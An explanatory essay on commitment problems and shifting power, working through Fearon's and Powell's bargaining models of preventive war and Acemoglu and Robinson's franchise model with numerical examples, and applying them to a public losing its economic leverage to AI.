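# Commitment problems under shifting power: why a public losing its leverage cannot rely on promises, and why it may still fail to act

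## Why promises from a party that is gaining power are hard to believe

In bargaining theory, a *commitment problem* arises when two sides would both prefer some deal to a fight, but the deal fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and nothing can stop that side from doing so. Shifts in power are a common cause. A party that expects to be stronger next year can promise today to keep treating the other side well, but the other side may have no way to enforce that promise next year. Political scientists use this reasoning to explain why states start wars they know to be wasteful, and economists use it to explain why ruling elites gave poorer people the vote. More recently, some writers have applied it to AI, which may one day do most of the work that now gives ordinary people leverage over governments and employers.

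In an invented country, a small group owns the machines and everyone else does the work. The economy will produce 100 units of income this year and 900 over the next nine. The owners still need the workers this year, but from next year they will not, because the machines will run themselves. The workers can see this coming, and their one strong move is a general strike. It would shut the country down, destroy all of this year's income, and end with a new constitution that gives the workers half of all income from then on. If the strike is sure to succeed, it leaves each side with 450 units.

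The owners would like to avoid this, and they can afford to. If they promised the workers half of the income this year and every later year, each side would have 500. But next year a strike will no longer stop anything. The workers might still get 45 of the later 900 units, out of charity or because they can still make some trouble. The owners would save 405 by paying that instead of the promised 450, and the workers know this. The owners also cannot settle the matter in advance with cash. Even if they hand over all of this year's income, the workers have 100 now and 45 later, far less than 450. So the workers strike, and the country loses 100 units that neither side wanted to lose.

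The owners are the *rising party*, the side whose bargaining power everyone expects to grow, and the workers are the *declining party*, whose power everyone expects to shrink. *Leverage* is something a party can withhold from the other side, or a cost it can impose, to get better terms. The workers have leverage this year and will lack it next year. A party's *disagreement payoff* is what it gets if bargaining breaks down. This year that is 450 for each side, but the workers' payoff drops to 45 once the machines run themselves. The *bargaining surplus* is what is left to share after each side gets its disagreement payoff. Here it is 100, the income that the strike would destroy.

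Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement payoff, which is what it would get if the two sides reached no agreement. That payoff may differ from what the side is used to. An agreement can therefore be peaceful and acceptable to both sides and still leave the weaker one worse off than if they had never met.

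The strike is a *preventive action*, a costly step that a party takes now because it expects a worse position later. Wars, revolts and forced changes of institutions can also be preventive. The workers want to *lock in* a share of future income, which means securing it in a form that outlasts the power that won it. One such form is an *entrenched protection*, a right or institution that is hard to reverse, such as a constitutional rule. The year they have left is their *window of leverage*, the period in which they can still extract binding terms.

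The story rests on the assumption that the new constitution will hold in years when the workers cannot defend it. If the owners could discard it as easily as they could break a promise, the strike would gain the workers nothing, and they would have no reason to call it.

A contract would solve the problem if someone would enforce it, but nobody does this between states. Countries have courts, but judges rely on the government to carry out their rulings, and the government may be the rising party or may have come to depend on it. Repeated dealings can sometimes substitute for a court, since each side keeps its word for fear of what the other will do next time, but this works badly when one side is losing power. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) describes a model by Rui de Figueiredo in which two political parties alternate in office and each can repeal the other's policies. Evenly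 matched parties can leave each other's policies in place because each fears retaliation, but a party that seldom governs cannot threaten much, so its rival repeals its policies freely. When the weak party does hold office, it adds procedures to its policies that make them less efficient but hard to undo.

Such promises can be unreliable even when they are made in good faith. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) assumed that each side understands the other's motives perfectly and that those motives never change. He used the example of 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wished to promise that it would not press so hard in the Balkans as to endanger Austria-Hungary. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive policy, so Russia would have drifted into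 one, whatever its leaders had intended. Fearon thought such a pledge was too plainly unenforceable to be worth proposing. He thought the fear of Russia made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

### Preventive and pre-emptive action

Germany's worry about Russia was a preventive motive because it concerned the balance of power years ahead. A party acts *pre-emptively* when it expects an attack now. Fearon illustrates pre-emption with two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to do so. The prospect of meeting again does not help, because the loser would be dead and unable to retaliate.

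A party that acts preventively may not expect an attack. As Fearon puts it, such a party "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown. The workers in the story fear a peaceful settlement at 45 units, not being shot by the owners.

Governments often blur "pre-emptive" and "preventive". Israeli officials called their June 2025 attack on Iran a pre-emptive strike, though a war to keep a rival from building nuclear weapons later is preventive by these definitions. Fearon judged preventive motives more common and more important than pre-emptive ones. He noted that even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, they did not reason like the gunslingers until late in the crisis, if at all.

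### Where the idea comes from

The economist Thomas Schelling treated conflict as a kind of bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Even enemies usually share an interest in avoiding the worst outcomes, so much of the result depends on which threats and promises the other side can believe.

Fearon took up a puzzle that follows from this view. War is costly, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, yet they sometimes fail to reach it. A declining state's good reason to attack doesn't explain this failure, because the rising state has good reason to buy it off. Fearon found two explanations consistent with rational leaders: each side has an incentive to misrepresent what it privately knows about its own strength or resolve, and the two sides may face a commitment problem. He thought a third explanation, that the prize can't be divided, was possible but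 less convincing, since states can usually add side-payments. He didn't claim that the ingredients of his argument were new, and he named Stephen Van Evera as the only scholar he knew of who had analysed credible commitment in preventive war at any length.

Fearon also noted that a rising state can sometimes remove its rival's reason for attacking early by giving away part of its new strength. In the old European balance-of-power diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. The owners in the story could likewise sign over half of the machines this year. That would be worth more to the workers than any promise about income, provided that their ownership was still respected afterwards.

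In 2000, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson applied similar reasoning to domestic politics in a theory of the *franchise*, the right to vote. A rich elite under threat of revolution cannot satisfy the poor with promises of future redistribution, because the threat will pass, so it may extend the franchise to them instead. Powell then showed that this theory relies on the same mechanism as models of war, of secession and of the two alternating parties. In each, the sides divide a stream of benefits but cannot commit to future divisions, and what either could lock in by force changes over time. Waste is unavoidable when a large, rapid shift of power exceeds the bargaining surplus, the amount a deal would save. In the invented country, the workers' fallback drops by 405 units, while a deal would save only 100.

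### Why AI raises the question for whole publics

The owners offered good terms while they needed the workers, and some writers think much of modern politics has worked the same way. Jan Kulveit and coauthors made the general case in 2025 under the name *gradual disempowerment*. In Mohseni's summary, they hold that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thinking, and that automation removes this reliance. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but the reliance on labour has helped keep the systems serving them without anyone having to demand it.

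Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies care about ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and people can affect who stays in power, through votes or credible threats. AI that could do nearly all work would end the first reason. It would also weaken the second, since Drago and Laine expect machines to replace people in armies and government offices.

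Drago and Laine draw a comparison with *rentier states*, which get most of their income from oil or minerals and so have less need for a productive, taxable population. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has more than $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals, but an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. If taxes on AI companies came to fill government budgets as oil does, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse was setting in. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average state's revenue among the mostly rich members of the OECD. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

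*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the units of text that AI models process, recommends passing such taxes before governments lose all incentive to do so. This advice is preventive, although the paper uses the word "preemptively".

Drago and Laine themselves complicate the oil comparison by quoting the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income per head, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among small children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109. (*Position* lists Oman among the countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.) Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers want above all to survive in power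 and spend according to the threats they perceive. If they are right, a public can keep some leverage after the state stops depending on it for revenue, as long as its rulers have reason to fear it.

Norway is a different kind of exception. Its oil fund is worth over $300,000 per citizen, and the country had a stable democracy and a capable, fairly honest bureaucracy before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This gives some support to the idea that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them if people build them in time. The support is weaker than it looks for the AI case, because Norwegians kept working and paying taxes throughout.

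Whether AI will end the need for workers is also disputed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes optimists who expect people to learn AI-assisted versions of their jobs and retraining to absorb job losses, as in earlier waves of automation. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni cites, argues that well-paid human work could survive even if AI were better at every task, because the total amount of AI is limited. But he allows that if energy can always be turned into more computing, starving people to make more AI could be profitable.

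European governments still rely heavily on taxing workers. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models what happens when automation moves income from labour to capital, which EU countries tax more lightly. In its benchmark case, value added, a measure of what the economy produces, rises by 12%, but the public deficit grows by nearly one percentage point of value added. Governments therefore have a financial reason to care about jobs, though it may not last. The model holds tax rules fixed, whereas a real government short of payroll taxes can tax capital more heavily, and the more it raises that way, the less it depends on workers for revenue.

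*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online response to Kulveit and coauthors, accepts that wages may vanish but argues that humanity as a whole would not lose out, because income would go to the human owners of capital and people could tax whatever AI systems earned. It considers the likelier danger to be the concentration of power among a small number of owners, executives and officials. This is a serious objection to the claim that everyone would lose control, but workers without shares would still depend on those same people to keep paying them. The response adds that a gradual process leaves time to understand the problem and act later. Under the commitment argument, however, waiting is risky, because the public may lose its power to act in the same years that the evidence becomes clearer.

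Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that the gradual scenarios show a society sliding toward disaster without meaningful opposition, with feedback loops that only make things worse. Jedlička expects people to organize and resist, perhaps well before the technology arrives, because they respond to what they think is coming. The workers in the invented country do this, but they all act together and their strike is certain to succeed. Real publics can seldom count on either condition.

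How believable a promise is also depends on who is gaining power. It may be the people who own or control AI, in which case a working state could still tax them and hold them to a bargain. It may be governments that use AI to raise revenue, keep order and fight with fewer people. No higher authority can hold a government to its promises, so the only constraint is whatever force its constitution and elections retain. Or it may be the AI systems themselves. Mohseni models this last case, but notes that if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the other party is whoever controls it. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed letting AI systems make contracts and hold property, so that both they and humans would gain from repeated trade. Their proposal leaves out the most capable systems, which might need nothing that humans could offer.

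## Models of war: how large a shift in power makes bargaining fail

Two people have $100 to divide, and either of them can start a fight instead. A fight costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so on average it is worth $30 to each. Any split that leaves both with more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31, is better for both than fighting. Fearon used this example to show why war is puzzling, since fighting would cost the two a total of $40 that they could share by settling.

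The puzzle remains even when the odds are lopsided. If one of the two were certain to win, victory would still cost that person $20, so any offer above $80 would be better than fighting. Slantchev (2014) points out in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy* that even a side that is sure to lose can hold out for something, because it can inflict losses on the winner.

Fearon therefore found some familiar explanations of war incomplete. Kenneth Waltz had argued that wars occur because no higher authority prevents them, and Bruce Bueno de Mesquita had argued that they can occur when both sides expect to gain more than they lose. Neither argument explains why both sides don't sign one of the settlements they prefer to war.

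Two sides may want a prize that cannot be divided, such as a throne. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell argued that they could still draw lots for it, with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the losses of fighting. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. But the loser of the draw might refuse to hand over the prize and fight for it anyway. Powell therefore concluded that an indivisible prize is a commitment problem, not a separate explanation for war.

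### The inefficiency condition

Powell gives four conditions for this kind of commitment problem. The sides are dividing a stream of benefits and cannot settle its future division in advance, each side can lock in a share by force, using force causes a loss, and what each side could lock in changes over time.

Suppose an income of 1 arrives every period. Income that arrives one period later is worth only a fraction δ as much, where δ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. The whole stream is then worth

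B = 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

Call the rising party 1 and the declining party 2. If they fight, the winner takes the whole stream for good, but the fighting destroys a fraction d of it. Party 1 wins with probability p. On average, then, each side can secure by fighting

M₁ = p(1 − d)/(1 − δ) for the rising party, and

M₂ = (1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ) for the declining party.

Everyone expects p to increase next period and then stay at its new level. The rising party would like to buy off an attack now, while it is weak. It can hand over all of this period's income, which is 1. It can also promise later income, but the declining party will believe only part of that promise. From next period the rising party will be able to secure M₁(t+1) by force, where t is the current period, and it will never settle for less. The declining party can hope for at most the rest, B − M₁(t+1), and has to wait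 a period for it. The best offer that it can believe is therefore worth

1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)].

It will fight if force can secure more than that:

M₂(t) > 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)].

This period's income plus the discounted value of everything after it is the whole stream, so 1 + δB equals B, and the right-hand side shortens to B − δM₁(t+1). Swapping terms across and subtracting M₁(t) from both sides gives

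δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

Under what Powell calls the *inefficiency condition*, bargaining fails when the discounted rise in what the rising party can secure by force is larger than the bargaining surplus. The surplus here is the value that fighting would destroy.

When the balance of power does not change, the left-hand side is slightly negative, because the same military prospects are worth a little less a period later. The surplus is never negative, so the condition cannot hold. Powell used this in 2004 to connect the condition with a standard result about repeated games: players who meet repeatedly in unchanging circumstances, and who care enough about the future, always have some way to cooperate without waste.

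### A worked example

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10, and fighting destroys 20% of it, leaving 8. The rising party has a 0.3 chance of winning now and a 0.7 chance from next period on.

If they fight now, the declining party can expect 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 and the rising party 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. If they wait, the rising party will be able to secure 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 from next period, which leaves the declining party at most 4.4, or 3.96 after discounting. Even with all of this period's income added, the declining party gets at most 4.96 by waiting. So it fights, although peace would have given the two parties 10 to share instead of 8. The condition for war is met because the discounted rise, 0.9 × 5.6 − 2.4 = 2.64, is larger than the surplus of 2.

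A permanent 60–40 split would have been better for both parties, giving the declining party 6 instead of 5.6 and the rising party 4 instead of 2.4. But next period the rising party could get 5.6 by fighting, so it would no longer accept 4. Because it cannot commit in advance to accepting 4, its future strength leaves it with only 2.4.

If the rising party's chance of winning instead rises only to 0.4, it could get 3.2 by force next period. That is less than the 4 it would get from the 60–40 split, so it would not go to war to overturn that split. Waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 6.8 = 7.12 to the declining party, more than the 5.6 it would get by fighting now, so peace holds. The discounted rise is only 0.48. With these numbers, the condition starts to hold when the chance of winning rises by about 0.31.

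That threshold depends heavily on how destructive the fighting is. A rise of about 0.16 would be enough if fighting destroyed 10% of the stream, but the rise would have to be about 0.51 if it destroyed 30%. If fighting destroyed 37.5% or more, the condition could not hold even if the rising party were certain to win next period. Patience matters less, and for very patient parties the condition reduces to a rise larger than d/(1 − d), which is 0.25 when fighting destroys 20%.

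Bargaining also fails in this example partly because too little money is available at the start. The declining party needs 5.6 to stay at peace and can count on 3.96 later, so it would want 1.64 at once, but only 1 is available. In a later handbook chapter by Powell, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, income varies from period to period, and fighting becomes more likely in bad times because the side that wants peace has less to hand over. Powell notes that capital markets or foreign aid could ease the problem. In the example, a loan of 0.64 would close the gap if the lender could make the rising party repay it.

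### Who gets the surplus

The figures 4.96 and 7.12 are upper bounds, calculated by assuming that from the next period the declining party gets everything above the minimum the rising party could secure by force. That assumption is reasonable in Powell's version of the model, where the declining party makes all the offers. In Fearon's version, the rising party makes the demands, and once it is strong it leaves its opponent with no more than the value of fighting.

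This changes the result for small shifts. Suppose again that the rising party's chance of winning goes from 0.3 to 0.4. Next period the declining party's value of fighting will be 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, and the rising party will leave it with exactly that. Waiting is then worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4.8 = 5.32, which is less than 5.6, so the declining party fights now. The rise needed to make it fight falls from about 0.31 to about 0.06.

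| | Chance stays at 0.3 | Rises to 0.4 | Rises to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining party's value of fighting now | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Most it can get by waiting, if it receives all of the later surplus | 7.84 | 7.12 | 4.96 |
| Most it can get by waiting, if the rising party receives all of it | 6.04 | 5.32 | 3.16 |

When the chance rises to 0.7, war occurs no matter who makes the offers. Powell calls the condition sufficient, meaning that fighting is certain wherever it holds, but fighting can also occur where it does not. Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, finds another way this can happen: slow shifts can also cause war if they go on for long enough.

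Fearon gives a condition for the version in which the rising party makes the demands. It differs in form because he treats the cost of war as a fixed sum, paid once, and not as a fraction of the stream. The declining party attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising party's chances of winning now and later, and c is the declining party's own cost of war. The rising party's cost doesn't appear, because the rising party keeps whatever peace saves. As both sides become very patient, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so almost any shift is enough for war. Powell criticised a similar feature in a later model of Fearon's. A one-off cost becomes trivial beside an endless stream of benefits, so fighting is in effect free. He thought it more natural to let war destroy a share of the stream.

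Fearon also noticed that the declining party has its own commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting next period rather than accept bigger demands, its bargaining position would not get worse and it would have no need to attack now. But it cannot credibly make that threat, because by next period it will be better off giving in.

Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, start from the same version but let the rising state respond by keeping some trade barriers. These barriers shrink the market over which the two states would fight a trade war. Both states are poorer as a result, but the declining state has less to gain from attacking.

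### Striking first and giving ground

Powell showed that the same condition covers both a state in slow decline and the gunslingers of the previous section, each afraid of being shot in the back. A side that could attack first but keeps talking gives that chance to its opponent, which is itself a shift in power. Suppose a state's chance of winning is p + f if it attacks and p − f if its opponent does. For patient states, bargaining must fail when the gap between these chances, 2f, is larger than d/(1 − d). If fighting destroys 20% (d = 0.2), the threshold is 0.25, the same as for a rising rival.

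Concessions can shift power too. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, and the Winter War followed. Fearon writes that one of the Finns' main reasons for refusing was the fear that Stalin would use the islands to press them for more.

### Why better information does not repair the failure

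In the worked example, both sides know the odds, the cost of fighting, and what the other wants. In many explanations of war, the two sides instead disagree about who is stronger, and fighting settles the question. Fearon points out that preventive war can happen partly because both sides agree that power is about to shift. If the declining party doubted that its rival was about to grow stronger, it would have less reason to attack.

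The example also supports Slantchev's related point about uncertainty. Suppose the declining party doesn't know whether its rival's chance will rise to 0.4 or to 0.7, and expects to receive all of the later surplus. If the two are equally likely, waiting is worth 6.04 on average, so the declining party stays at peace. It attacks only if it thinks the larger rise is at least 70% likely. Better information could therefore start a war as well as prevent one.

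Powell had historical reasons to look for causes of war other than ignorance. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Fearon, who compiled these figures, doubted that fighters who had faced each other for years were still badly informed about each other's strength.

Powell's other example is the approach of the Second World War, when Britain became less willing to make concessions as it learned more about Hitler. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of "accommodating him" if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. This doesn't fit the usual models in which ignorance causes war. In those models, a state that learns exactly what its opponent would accept always prefers to concede it, because it would lose more by fighting.

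Uncertainty clearly played some part. Hitler ordered the attack on Poland for 26 August 1939, but called it off less than four hours after giving the order, after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. Powell judges that if Hitler had been sure of British resolve, he would still have fought, but later, when Germany was better armed. Powell admits that this is a claim about what might have happened. Even if he is right, the case only weakens the argument that uncertainty caused the war, without showing that a shift in power did.

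### Why goodwill does not repair it either

As with Russia in 1914, the rising party may be sincere. In the example, it would get 4 from a permanent 60–40 split and 2.4 from a war, so it has good reason to intend to keep its promise. But Slantchev stresses that its incentives will have changed by the time it has to keep the promise.

Fearon's example is Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. He thinks the war that followed was meant to stop Iraq from gaining great power over the oil market. People could worry about this without knowing Saddam Hussein's future intentions, because with fewer sellers competing, the price of oil would have gone up whoever was in charge.

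Goodwill would help if it lasted and if the declining party could count on it. A rising party that would be content with 4 next period, when force could bring it 5.6, could offer more today and be believed. But it has to prove this while it is still weak, when a party that plans to break its word would make the same promise. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss this problem for a United States that might gain overwhelming power through AI and would like to reassure its rivals beforehand. They describe two obstacles. The first is that restraint today is weak evidence of restraint later, because other countries constrain the United States now and might not be able to then. The second is that the people in charge may change, or may want different things once they have the power to get them.

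Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are unsure how much power AI will bring or how Washington would use it. A rival that already doubts the danger needs less reassurance to stay at peace. Gestures that require a sacrifice can also help, but a government that secretly planned to exploit its advantage might make the same sacrifice. To rule that out, the losses from breaking the promise would have to exceed what such a government could gain, and Patell and Guest think that gain could look enormous.

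### What the model assumes

In the model, each of the two parties acts as one person. Real governments contain factions, and Powell shows that this alone can produce a war that would not occur between unified states. Suppose a ruling faction is more likely to stay in office if it fights and wins. It may then choose war even when a settlement would be better for the country, because it prefers a large share of what is left after a war to a smaller share of what peace would bring. The rival faction would promise it a good share in return for peace, but no one could enforce that promise once the rival took office. A third party can also change the results, since a foreign backer who switches sides could suddenly shift the balance between the other two.

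The model also assumes that fighting is decisive. The winner takes the whole stream and keeps it for ever, which is why force is worth as much as 5.6 to the declining party. Slantchev points out that this leaves out stalemates and negotiated endings, and describes models in which the two sides can fight to a draw and resume bargaining. In some of these, fighting slows the rival's growth until a settlement becomes possible. A declining party that could win only a temporary advantage would have less reason to attack.

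Peace costs nothing in the model, but in reality states spend heavily to deter each other. Powell therefore describes another way war can start, without any shift in power. If two states spend more each year on deterring each other than a war would destroy, at least one of them does better by trying to eliminate the other. President Eisenhower considered something like this in 1953. He worried that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship, and wondered whether the country had a duty "to initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate". A war started for that reason could easily be mistaken for a response to Soviet growth.

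Finally, the rising party's chance of winning in the model goes up from one period to the next, and neither side can choose this shift, slow it down or bargain over it. Powell came to see this as a weakness, because a state that is losing power can usually make up some of the loss by spending more on arms.

It is also unclear whether power ever shifts as fast as the condition requires. A 0.31 rise in the chance of winning a war is a large change from one round of bargaining to the next. In 2004 Powell repeated his earlier suggestion that differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly to cause war in this way, though he thought it very hard to choose realistic numbers for such a simple model. In the handbook chapter he wrote that the need for such a large shift "may seem substantively suspect" and called the importance of the mechanism an open question.

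Shifts of that size are easiest to see in elected legislatures, where a few seats can decide which party gets the majority and all its powers. Powell considers the strongest statistical evidence for the mechanism to be from legislatures. Rui de Figueiredo and Richard Vanden Bergh tested de Figueiredo's model of two alternating parties using American state laws that make government agencies follow set procedures. Democrats were more likely to pass such laws when they expected to lose control soon. But the rule that a bare majority wins is an institution that both parties respect. Powell warns that where institutions are weak, it is much less clear what could make power shift so quickly.

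## Models of democratization: why rulers under threat give votes and not only money

Street unrest can shift power much faster than economic growth can. A crowd that could bring down a government during a food shortage may have gone home by the next harvest. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson use such shifts to explain why rulers in nineteenth-century Europe extended the vote.

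Extending the vote was expensive for the rich. British taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867, when the second of three major reform acts passed, to about 19% in 1927. A frightened elite could have kept its power and handed out money instead, and Acemoglu and Robinson's model shows when that would have been enough to prevent a revolution.

### The model

A rich elite governs a country in which most people are poor. Each year is either quiet or a year of unrest, and the chance of unrest is q, whatever happened the year before. In a year of unrest the poor can stage a revolution, which always succeeds. The revolution destroys part of the capital, the poor take the rest, and the elite loses everything. In a quiet year a revolution would destroy all the capital, so nobody attempts one.

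Once both sides have seen what kind of year it is, the elite decides whether to extend the franchise. If it does not, it sets the tax rate itself. The state divides the revenue equally among everyone, so a tax moves income towards the poor. The poor then decide whether to revolt. If they have the vote, they set the taxes in that year and every later one, because they are the majority and the model does not allow the vote to be taken back.

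Taxes have a ceiling. A unit of capital earns A in the market, where the state can tax it, or a smaller amount B at home, where it cannot. If the tax rate goes above (A − B)/A, everyone moves their capital home and the state collects nothing.

In a year of unrest the poor are the declining party, even though they look strong, because with probability 1 − q they will pose no threat the next year. The elite is the rising party, and in a quiet year it does best by setting the tax to zero. Acemoglu and Robinson look for *Markov perfect equilibria*, outcomes in which each side always does what is best for it in the present circumstances, regardless of what anyone did or promised earlier. The elite will therefore pay only in years of unrest. The vote is worth more to the poor than these payments because it lets them set taxes in quiet years too.

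### A worked example

Let A be 1 and B be 0.5, so that the highest workable tax is 50%. The poor make up 80% of the population and own one unit of capital each, while each rich person owns six, so the average is two units per person. The discount factor is 0.9, so an income of 1 a year forever is worth 10. A revolution leaves 55% of the capital intact.

With no taxes, a poor person earns 1 a year, worth 10 in all. After a revolution, the poor split 55% of the capital, and each earns 1.375 a year, worth 13.75 in all. They will therefore revolt in the first year of unrest unless the elite offers something better.

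If the poor have the vote, they set the tax at 50%. A poor person keeps 0.5 and receives 1 from the state, for a total of 1.5 a year, worth 15. This is better for the poor than a revolution, because democracy destroys nothing.

The elite would rather pay only when it has to. The most it can do without giving up power is to set the 50% tax in every year of unrest. This gives a poor person an extra 0.5 this year and, with probability q, an extra 0.5 in each later year. All the later years together count for 9 after discounting, so the offer is worth

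10 + 0.5 × (1 + 9q) = 10.5 + 4.5q.

If q is 0.9, this comes to 14.55, and the poor stay at peace. Even a tax of about 41% in years of unrest, a little below the maximum, would be enough. If q is 0.1, the offer is worth only 10.95. The poor would revolt, so the elite gives them the vote. The elite does this whenever q is below about 0.72.

| Outcome, starting in a year of unrest | Worth to each poor person | Worth to each rich person |
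|---|---|---|
| No concessions and no revolution | 10 | 60 |
| Highest possible transfers, q = 0.1 | 10.95 | 56.2 |
| Revolution | 13.75 | 0 |
| Highest possible transfers, q = 0.9 | 14.55 | 41.8 |
| The vote | 15 | 40 |

An enforceable promise would cost the elite less than the vote. If a court could make the rich pay each poor person 0.375 every year, the poor would have as much as a revolution could bring them, and each rich person would keep 45 instead of 40. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), explaining the economics prize it awarded to Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson, works through a simplified one-round version of the theory and also finds that the elite never democratizes when the two sides can sign binding agreements.

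### Why a frequent threat can delay the vote

In the model, a well-organized public that is always ready to revolt gets money rather than the vote. The poor can trust the elite to keep paying because the threat of revolt returns nearly every year. A public that can rarely threaten revolt has no such assurance, so it has to get something lasting, such as the vote, while it can.

Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state in the 1880s without handing over power, while Britain and France extended the vote. Their German example is complicated by the fact, which they also note, that German men over 25 could vote after 1870. However, the parliament these men elected could not choose the government.

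The paradox holds only at some levels of inequality. Greater inequality raises the value of q above which transfers are enough, because a richer elite makes revolution more tempting. If each rich person in the example owned five units of capital, transfers would be enough whenever q was above 0.55. With seven units, q would have to be above 0.84. Below about 3.3 units the poor would gain nothing from a revolution. Above about 9.3 they would revolt even if they had the vote, since a 50% tax would give them less than they could seize.

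The tax ceiling matters in a similar way. If the rich could shelter their capital so well that no tax above 37.5% would work, the vote would be worth less than a revolution. For a public that expects to live off taxes on other people's capital, the value of the vote therefore depends on how much of that capital it could tax.

### The correction to the main result

Acemoglu and Robinson's main result, Proposition 1, is that below the dividing line the elite extends the vote at the first unrest, and above it the elite pays transfers. They later posted a correction to the proposition, *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018), and Castañeda Dower and colleagues replied in *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020). The example shows that, even below the line, the elite does not always extend the vote at the first unrest.

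Suppose q is 0.5 and everyone expects the elite to extend the vote whenever there is unrest. The elite could instead pay the maximum this year and put off extending the vote until the next unrest, probably a year or two away. A poor person would value this at 14.59, more than the 13.75 from a revolution, and would wait. But at the next unrest the elite would want to delay again. Once the poor understood the vote was never coming, they would revolt, because the payments alone would be worth only 12.75 to them.

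So a gamble can be stable in which the elite delays extending the vote about 82% of the time and the poor respond to a delay with revolution about 4% of the time. Neither extending the vote at once nor always delaying it is stable.

This trouble arises in the example when q is between about 0.21 and 0.72. The two cases in the table lie outside that range. With q at 0.1, the next unrest is on average ten years away, and a delay is worth only 12.87 to the poor. They would revolt rather than accept it, so the elite extends the vote at once. With q at 0.9, transfers are enough to prevent a revolt.

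Castañeda Dower and colleagues treat democratization as a matter of degree. In Acemoglu and Robinson's original model it is all or nothing, and they argue that giving the vote to only some of the poor would commit the elite to nothing if those new voters remained a minority. But a reform could also give the poor partial control, such as some chance of setting taxes in any year without a threat of revolt.

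This removes the gap in the example. The elite can offer just enough control to make the poor no worse off than after a revolution, on top of the highest transfers in years of unrest. The poor need to control taxes in about 69% of quiet years when q is 0.1, 44% when q is 0.5, and none when q is above 0.72. The elite can no longer gain by delaying, because the poor do not expect a reform worth more than a revolution and so have no reason to wait. The original conclusion still holds, but as a matter of degree, with the elite giving up more power the rarer the threat is. This version still assumes that partial control is permanent, just as the original assumed the full vote was.

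### When the threat will never return

In the invented country, machines will run themselves from next year, so this year's unrest is the workers' last. In the model, q falls to zero and stays there. Anything the elite promises for later years is worth nothing, so its best offer of transfers is worth 10.5 to the poor, which is the 10 they would have without concessions plus a single payment of 0.5.

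A public that will be dangerous again can also enforce promises by resolving to revolt at the next unrest if the elite has stopped paying in the meantime. Acemoglu and Robinson find in an appendix that the elite can then keep power with transfers over a wider range of q, because it also pays something in quiet years. By their condition, the value of q above which transfers are enough falls from 0.72 to about 0.27 in the example, so the elite must still expect unrest in more than one year out of four. If no further unrest is coming, the public cannot punish the elite for breaking its promises.

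The vote is worth 15 only because the model makes it permanent. It would be worth less if the poor could lose it in any year after this one and then went back to earning 1 a year for good. A 1% chance of losing it each year lowers its value to 14.59, and a 10% chance lowers it to 12.63. At about 3.7%, the vote is worth no more than a revolution whose gains are certain to last, and a more patient public would tolerate even less risk. If the gains from a revolution were just as likely to be lost, the poor would still prefer the vote, but both would be worth less.

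The example also limits how much the losers can lose. The elite in this model can refuse to share its income but cannot take what the poor earn, so a poor person always has at least 1 a year. The model's "capital" includes human capital, meaning people's skills and ability to work. If machines made those worthless, poor people who lost the vote would each have less than 1 a year.

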